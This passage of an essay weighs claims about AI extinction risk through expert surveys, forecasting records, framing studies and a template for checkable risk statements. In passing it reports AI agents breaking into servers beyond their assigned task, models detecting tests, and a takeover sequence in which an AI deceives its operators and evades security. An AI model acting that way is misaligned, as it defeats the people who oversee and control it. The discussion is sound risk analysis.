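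Her colleague Will Douglas Heaven, who apparently wrote the other answer, also accepts that AI could kill individuals, perhaps if a swarm of agents attacked vital infrastructure. He thinks a new pathogen or a collapse of the world economy is possible but improbable. He flatly rejects the idea that AI could kill all of us. Business Today summarises one contributor as arguing that no realistic path leads from present-day AI capabilities to the death of everyone.

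Huckins is right to give some weight to a good forecasting record, but we would need a full list of the forecasts, including the ones that failed, to judge how much. The successes she mentions concern capability and alignment, so they don't directly test the same people's claims about the final steps to human extinction.

Heaven's answer is persuasive about current systems, but people he disagrees with, including Coxon and Hubinger, accept it for those systems. To reject their forecast, he also needs a reason to think later systems won't acquire the missing abilities, or that people could control them if they did.

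### Why the same incidents persuade one side and not the other

Aisha reads METR's finding about the Hugging Face attack as a case of agents doing what people had told them to do, which was to pass a test, and she warns against attributing intentions to them. She also thinks that warnings about uncontrolled AI rest on a few incidents and "cherrypicked details". People worried about misalignment can accept her description of the agents and still be alarmed, because they don't think an AI needs malice to be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All* describes their further argument that a misaligned system might come to treat killing people as just another step towards its goal.

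That extension depends on open-ended goals, and nobody has shown that the Hugging Face agents had any. But the incident is evidence against the idea that an AI that is only doing its assigned task will respect the limits people set for it.

The two sides also disagree about which steps are hard. Soares thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to defeat us, so he is mostly uncertain about whether people will build such a system and whether its goals will be safe. Evidence of greater capability and unauthorised action bears directly on those questions. People who find RAND's obstacles convincing think the hard steps come later, when an AI has to reach isolated communities and keep its machines running, and breaking into a company's servers does little to help with either.

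The conclusion people should draw also depends on their prior beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a break-in of this kind is twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who started with a 1% chance of catastrophe should move to about 2%, while someone who started with 30% should move to about 46%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence, but the first may still feel safe while the second may want to stop the research.

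Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so a worried observer may discount good behaviour, and a sceptic may suspect that a badly behaved agent was playing along with a fiction. Tests would be more informative if they were harder for models to recognise and compared a model's behaviour with and without the supposed motive. If increasingly capable models stopped going beyond their instructions in such tests, worried researchers would have a reason to lower their estimates of the risk. Sceptics would have a reason to raise theirs if an agent kept operating for weeks while its developers were trying to shut it down.

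## What surveys and forecasts say about the probability

People who work on AI commonly start with estimates as far apart as 1% and 30%. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, a quarter put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania, who cites these figures in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

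### The main surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, from October 2023. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The fourth survey is from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its results.

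In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on various dangers spent months debating with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public.

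| Who answered | When | How many | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 1,321 | Advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (same survey) | October 2023 | 661 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | None | 10% | 19.4% |
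| AI researchers (same survey) | October 2023 | 655 | Advances in AI cause extinction or such disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | 1,489 | Extinction or such disempowerment, with three versions of the question combined | Varies | 10% | 18.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Some of the 80 experts | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% | – |
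| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 89 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Attendees of the 2026 summit | February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Only the tournament's forecasters gave a separate probability for extinction, and even the definition they used allowed for a few thousand survivors. Quoting any of the other figures as the chance that everyone dies is an error. Two researchers might both answer 10%, one thinking of extinction and the other of permanent disempowerment. Each answer is only an upper limit on the chance that person gives to extinction.

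Comments from the summit show that answers to the combined question can reflect different expectations and different definitions of disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. The question also didn't mention AI, so the 25% includes the risk from engineered plagues and nuclear war.

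In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the two groups' answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

### Estimates by individuals

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for the death of everyone by about September 2036. Some journalists reported an earlier deadline. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade", although the article itself correctly says "within the next decade". Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes Hubinger accurately but then restates his estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030. Both seem to have confused his deadline with Coxon's phrase "by the end of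 the decade".

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable to me". SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. In them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% at least, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, and an average of such statements would mostly reflect whom interviewers choose to approach.

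*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano's September warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Despite the headline, he was not estimating the probability of extinction, either in this warning or in his later remark about takeover.

### How the question changes the answer

One way advances in AI could destroy humanity is through people failing to control advanced AI. The second outcome in the table is therefore a case of the first and can't be more likely. Yet Grace and colleagues found a higher median and mean estimate for the second. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mention of losing control probably made disaster easier to imagine.

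Grace and colleagues also asked everyone to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. One would expect this to be at least as high as the figures in the table, because respondents were told to assume very advanced AI. Perhaps having to assign probabilities to good outcomes too lowered their estimates.

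The largest effect came from a related study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues mention. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after they saw the odds of some rare events as examples, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues doubt that such examples would affect AI researchers as much, because researchers are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

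The probability also depends on the size of the disaster. In the tournament, AI experts gave a median of 12% to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times their figure for extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13%, more than five times theirs. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a disaster of this size again in spring 2026. Bloomberg's journalists, whose article appears in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, regard the institute's polls as the best attempt at prediction they know of.

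Other studies ask about harms far smaller than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things carried on as usual. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a sum that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. NDTV reported these 18 separate judgements as a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI.

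Even specialists in forecasting can misreport a survey question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute presented a finding from its expert panel as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After criticism, it corrected *Introducing LEAP* to match the question it had asked. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress most resembled the rapid scenario. Someone who was certain of slow progress could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

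### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk nearly the same question as in the first row of the table. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, since people who choose to attend such an event tend to be worried already. But the Harvard question also supposed that AI development continued unimpeded, the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

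The summit has the same problem, since people who devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe usually think one is fairly likely. Surveys of AI researchers may also include too many who are optimistic about their field's potential, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns.

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at six leading conferences and journals, rather than choosing participants by reputation. The weakness is the low response rate, which was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the fourth survey. In the fourth, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question gave a chance of at least 10%. If everyone else among the 19,874 invited would have given a lower number, the true share would be about 4%.

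Nobody has good reason to believe anything so extreme, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers several reasons to think that the bias in the 2023 survey was small:

- The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.
- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few left in protest when extinction came up.
- Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.
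- Among people who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little, the median was still 5%.

The last point is the most persuasive, because someone who has hardly thought about the subject is unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about it. AI Impacts concedes that a few researchers refuse to take part because of their views. The fourth survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Respondents answered it a year and a half before the break-ins of summer 2026.

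A representative sample only shows what AI researchers think, and they could all be wrong. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the objection that the wording of the questions promotes a preoccupation with extinction. Such bias would remain even if everyone surveyed replied.

### Why the median and the mean differ

Suppose nine researchers give these answers: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median (the middle answer) is 5%, and the mean (the total divided by nine) is 16%. Both are close to the figures from the first question of the 2023 survey. If the most worried researcher had said 8% instead of 80%, the mean would have halved to 8%, but the median would still be 5%.

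A few very worried respondents can raise the mean estimate a great deal. The median doesn't reflect how worried they are, which is a drawback if they know something the others don't. Anyone who reports only one should at least say which.

A small shift in opinion can also make the median jump from one round number to the next, because many people answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the first question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but it would be misleading to say that their concern doubled.

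### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by waiting for the result, but the same groups have also predicted how fast AI would advance, and they have often underestimated it. In 2016, the combined forecast of AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but if they keep moving in the same direction, the earlier ones were probably biased.

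Wording also affects these dates. In 2023, researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The date was 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked about every task and 2116 when they asked about every occupation.

Progress in mathematics has been especially surprising. The 2023 respondents thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve famous long-standing problems. Less than three years later, the L.A. Times reported that people were already using AI to answer questions that had been open for decades. Perhaps few of those questions are as hard as those in the survey, but the 22-year forecast looks far too long.

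The tournament's participants also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

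This record matters most for people who thought extinction unlikely because they expected AI to improve slowly. They now have less reason to think so and should probably raise their estimates, especially for the next few decades. The record matters much less for people who expect powerful AI soon but think humans will keep control of it, or that some would survive a loss of control, because a mathematics contest doesn't test either belief. The AI experts were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters and less wrong about the Olympiad, but their 8.6% forecast was still poor and gives them little extra authority on whether everyone will die.

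### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify such a number. An insurer can count past accidents, but AI has never driven a species extinct, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any other kind of event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the danger from asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that a percentage makes a guess look more exact than it is. Shendruk makes the same complaint about Hubinger's 10%, which she says sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

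A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the chances of very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of fifty unrelated disasters a 1% chance, when the true chance of each is one in 10,000. Most likely none of them will happen. But even if the 1% estimates were right, there would be about a 60% chance that none happened, so the result would do little to show that the estimates were a hundred times too high.

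AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully depends on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be. If no trustworthy model exists, AI Impacts would rather use the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It adds that the surveys have disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. But it says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and that they are often a better reason to study the problem urgently than to act on the exact figures.

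How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety test is worth running if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. Every median in the table is higher than that, so a government could order the test without deciding who is right. A ten-year halt to AI research would mean giving up far more, perhaps including cures people would otherwise have had. If a halt were worthwhile only above 15%, the decision would depend on differences that the surveys can't resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger for a decision like the halt than for one like the test.

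Researchers who give similar probabilities may also want different policies. In the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, 34% of respondents said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34% said slower and 29% said at the current speed. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys asked different questions, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

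A low forecast doesn't show that precautions are unnecessary. As one of Hanania's readers points out, some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI in time. A doctor may give a patient with pneumonia a 98% chance of recovery because she expects him to take his antibiotics, and he would be foolish to stop taking them because of her forecast.

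## How to state a claim about catastrophic AI risk

A doctor who tells a patient he has a 98% chance of recovery can mislead him if she doesn't add "provided you take your antibiotics". Claims about AI tend to leave out more than that. People who warn of "doom" may not say who would suffer it, by when, or what would have to happen first, and people who call the danger "exaggerated" often leave out the same details. Psychologists have begun to measure what listeners assume when these details are missing.

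### What people hear in "extinction"

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction on 1,251 people in Britain. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity (Parfit used 99%), and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then judged whether the gap between 0% and 80% or the gap between 80% and 100% was greater. Only 23% agreed with Parfit that the second gap was greater.

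Other participants read altered versions, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The last two columns show the share who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was larger.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| Infertility | People lose the ability to have children, but the catastrophe doesn't kill them | 47% | 29% |
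| Reminder | A note points out that survivors could go on to a long future, and that extinction rules this out | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Humanity, if it survives, has a very long future without war, crime or depression | 77% | 67% |

The American result for infertility was not significantly different from the basic version. The others were, in both countries.

Of these, the reminder comes closest to a pure change of wording, because anyone could work out that an extinct species has no future. It roughly doubled the share of participants who thought extinction uniquely bad, although some may have taken it as a hint about what the researchers wanted them to consider. The utopia version adds a new fact, so its results are better evidence of what people value than of how wording sways them. People who work on reducing existential risk consistently thought extinction uniquely bad. When they warn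 of "extinction", they may be thinking mainly of the lost future, while their audience thinks of eight billion deaths.

Answers also depend on whether people consider extinction alone or alongside other problems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63% agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing this risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. These questions covered extinction from any cause. Most participants pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, but they split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual.

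Telling people the probability of extinction may not change what they want done. The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower this threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Their median threshold for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. But the two groups differed little in the priority they gave extinction relative to issues such as healthcare and education.

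### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics want less talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their editorial.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

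Their effect on concern about present harms was less clear. In the first experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but any distraction in individual readers seems small and unreliable. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

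Hoes announced on social media that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepted the finding but called the label "totally inappropriate". The label was at least an odd choice for announcing a study of how framing affects people.

People can worry about existential risk and present harms at the same time, but a regulator can't as easily assign the same inspector to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas. Some critics argue that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps, since ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear, and more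 investment need not stop anyone from dealing with present harms. To support the claim about institutions, critics would need evidence such as a regulator that moved staff from present harms to existential risk.

### What persuades people to act

Campaigners want to know which messages would get people to sign a petition or write to a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

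The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their experience. They consider a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which dramatised a nuclear war and affected public opinion, but reply that millions of people at the time had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That may be right, but their test can't confirm it, because it ranked messages without measuring why people preferred them. The ranking also shows only relative appeal, so even the lowest-ranked message might have persuaded many people.

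Campaigners may not have to choose a single theme. In July and August 2026 the message-testing firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety guardrails worked with men and women of both political leanings. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, though, and participants know they are there to react.

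Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares "extinction", "catastrophe" and "loss of control" as names for the same danger. Researchers could easily run one by giving readers the same article with only that term changed, then asking how many people they thought would die, whether humanity could recover, and how likely the danger was. If people who read "catastrophe" pictured a million deaths when the article meant that everyone would die, the softer word would have misinformed them, even if it also persuaded them.

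### Where the speakers disagree

*Why They Disagree* used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and premises. It paired each optimistic conclusion about extinction with each pessimistic one and, for 7,477 pairs, identified the premises where the two arguments first diverged. Of these disagreements, 40.1% were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts and 11.1% were about values. The rest were about present facts or definitions.

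Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and each argument appears in many pairs, so a few talkative guests could strongly affect the percentages. The share for values may also be too low, since people often don't mention values that seem obvious to them.

One example is the dispute over whether good AI systems could protect people from bad ones. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects many groups to build AI systems, so that good ones could stop any that went rogue. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block attempts at manipulation, as spam filters block junk email. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but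 they disagree on three questions that researchers can gather evidence on: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good systems could defeat bad ones, and whether people would get the chance to learn from a failure.

Disputes about AI as a successor depend much more on values. The study's closest comparison is a disagreement about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, says that 80% of conversations with her product make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the figure, but he values real human contact and doesn't want AI to replace it. A better survey of users would not settle their disagreement. Likewise, Faggella and Williams could agree on everything a future machine would do and still disagree about whether people should welcome it as our successor.

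The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about what kind of claim is worth considering. Andreessen calls the warnings untestable. He also calls them contradictory, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but dumb enough to follow a bad instruction blindly. Yudkowsky answers with a sequence of events in which an AI deceives its operators, finds holes in their security, reaches computers that nobody is watching closely, and improves itself there until it can kill everyone. The break-ins of summer 2026 are relevant to the early steps of this sequence but not to the last, so setting out the steps makes part of the claim testable, even for people who don't believe the ending.

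### For and against saying "extinction"

The best reason to say "extinction" is that some people mean it. When Soares says that everyone on the planet would die, it would be misleading to paraphrase him as warning of "serious societal harm". A surgeon who thinks a patient may die during surgery shouldn't speak only of "complications", even if the patient would find that easier to hear. "Extinction" is also clearer than "catastrophe", which could refer to a bad hurricane.

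The evidence for extinction is weaker than the evidence for the steps that would lead to it, and Carlsmith's argument ends in disempowerment. Anyone who says "extinction" when the argument supports only a loss of control overstates the argument.

The word "extinction" also makes the warning easier to dismiss. A critic can refute a prediction that everyone will die by showing that a few people on a remote island would plausibly survive, and the audience may then feel reassured about a disaster that would have killed billions. If the public debate is only about extinction, showing that people would survive will also seem to answer those who fear a future in which humans live comfortably but have no power.

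These objections apply only when "extinction" is used for outcomes other than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues' results are a reason to mention jobs and children as well, but they don't show which claims about AI risk are true. Someone who thinks everyone might die should say so and give that outcome its own probability. If she thinks permanent disempowerment is more likely, she should say that too, preferably first.

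### Failed prophecies of doom

Many people have heard such warnings before. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the writer recalls hiding under a school desk to practise for a Soviet missile attack, then hearing in the 1980s that smoke from a nuclear war would block out the sun and starve the survivors. As he remembers it, the next warning was that climate change would kill everyone within ten or twenty years. He has outlived these warnings, so he is sceptical of the claim that AI could wipe us out within a decade.

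These cases are less alike than they look. Scientists predicted that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, but there has been no nuclear war, so their forecast is untested. Warnings may also have helped people avoid some disasters. If anyone predicted that climate change would kill everyone by a date now past, that prediction failed, but the writer names nobody who made it.

Some predictions of catastrophe have clearly failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and nothing on that scale happened. Such failures are useful evidence because people would have been alive to record the catastrophe if it had happened. No one would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any past extinction predictions we can count must have failed.

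Failed predictions of doom are a fair reason to trust new ones less and to ask more of the people who make them, especially if they have predicted doom before. But those failures don't rule out a real danger, and they are weak evidence about AI, which differs from a bomb or a warming climate in the ways that matter to the argument. The writer also doesn't think repeated false alarms justify dismissing this one, but he wants those who warn to be "much more specific about the dangers they see".

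### The parts of a checkable claim

A specific claim about catastrophic risk has eight parts.

| Part | What to state | What often happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment, or a smaller disaster with its size | "Doom" |
| Who is affected | Everyone alive, most people, or the people of one region | "Us" |
| Time limit | A date | "Soon" |
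| Cause | Whether AI systems act against human wishes or people misuse them, and the main steps | "AI does it" |
| Conditions | What companies and governments do in the meantime | Nobody can tell whether the forecast assumes precautions |
| Probability, and whose it is | A number or range, and the person or group who believes it | "Experts say it could happen" |
| Reversibility | Whether people could recover, and what would stop them | "Permanent", without a reason |
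| What would change the speaker's mind | Something people could observe that would raise or lower the probability | Every result seems to confirm the claim |

Stating the cause also helps avoid misleading descriptions of AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that describing AI in human terms can hide the decisions people make in building and using it. For example, "The AI decides to kill us" leaves out the people who connected it to the weapons.

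Some people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, object that a number makes a guess look scientific. A speaker who shares that worry can give a wide range, or decline to give a number and explain why. A critic can still tell from the other seven parts what to argue with. A slogan doesn't have to contain all eight parts, as long as the people who use it can supply them when asked.

The numbers in this example are invented. Maria thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover by 2050. If one happens, she gives a 25% chance that everyone dies, a 60% chance that people survive but lose power permanently, and a 15% chance that they eventually regain control.

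| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and everyone dies | 20% × 25% | 5% |
| Takeover, and people lose power permanently | 20% × 60% | 12% |
| Takeover, and people recover | 20% × 15% | 3% |
| No takeover by 2050 | 100% − 20% | 80% |

Her probability of an existential catastrophe through takeover is 5% + 12%, or 17%. This excludes the 3% because people recover in that case, though millions might die first. An existential catastrophe could also happen without a takeover, if people use AI to build a weapon or gradually lose power, so her total for AI should be higher than 17% unless she thinks both are impossible.

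Her friend Tom accepts all these numbers. But he expects that in two-fifths of the cases in which everyone dies, the machines left behind would be conscious and kind, and he counts them as a good continuation of humanity. Two-fifths of 5% is 2%, so Tom puts existential catastrophe at 15%, compared with Maria's 17%. If Maria agrees with him about what the machines would be like, they expect the same events and disagree only about whether a good successor can make up for everyone's death, which no experiment on an AI system could settle.

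A journalist could truthfully report 20%, 17% or 5% as Maria's view of "the risk from AI".

### An alarm and a reassurance, rewritten

Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" has a clear outcome. But "could" fits any probability above zero, "the end of the decade" might mean 2029 or 2030, and the belief belongs to unnamed colleagues. Someone who held it personally might say this instead, again with invented numbers:

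> I think there is a 4% chance that AI systems will escape our control and kill everyone by the end of 2030 by taking the land and energy we need to live. I think there is another 6% chance that people will be alive then but will have lost power for good, because the systems would control the weapons and could copy themselves faster than we could shut them down. Both figures assume that companies keep developing AI at their present speed and no government stops them. I would double both figures if an AI agent kept itself running for a month while its developers tried to stop it, and halve them if the strongest models never resisted shutdown in two years of tests that they couldn't recognise as tests.

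This is less quotable than the original, and a reader can now disagree with any part of it.

The reassurance comes from a committee of the UK House of Lords. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but added that catastrophic risks "cannot be ruled out". A chance of one in a billion can't be ruled out, and neither can a chance of one in five. "Exaggerated" is just as vague unless we know whose estimate is too high, and what to do first is a separate question. A committee that wanted people to be able to check its view could say, with numbers that are also invented:

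> We think the chance that AI causes the death of every human being by 2040 is below 1 in 1,000. Isolated communities would probably survive an attack, and the machines would break down without people to maintain them. We think there is a 3% chance that AI helps cause a disaster that kills more than a million people, and we expect humanity would recover from it. The chance that people permanently lose power to AI is about 1%. These figures assume governments test the strongest models before release. We would raise our figure for extinction sharply if robots learned to run power stations and chip factories without human help.

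The two speakers' estimates of the probability of extinction still differ by a factor of at least 40, even though the committee's estimate covers ten more years. But the committee has now given the machines' need for human maintenance as its reason, and both sides can watch whether that need disappears.
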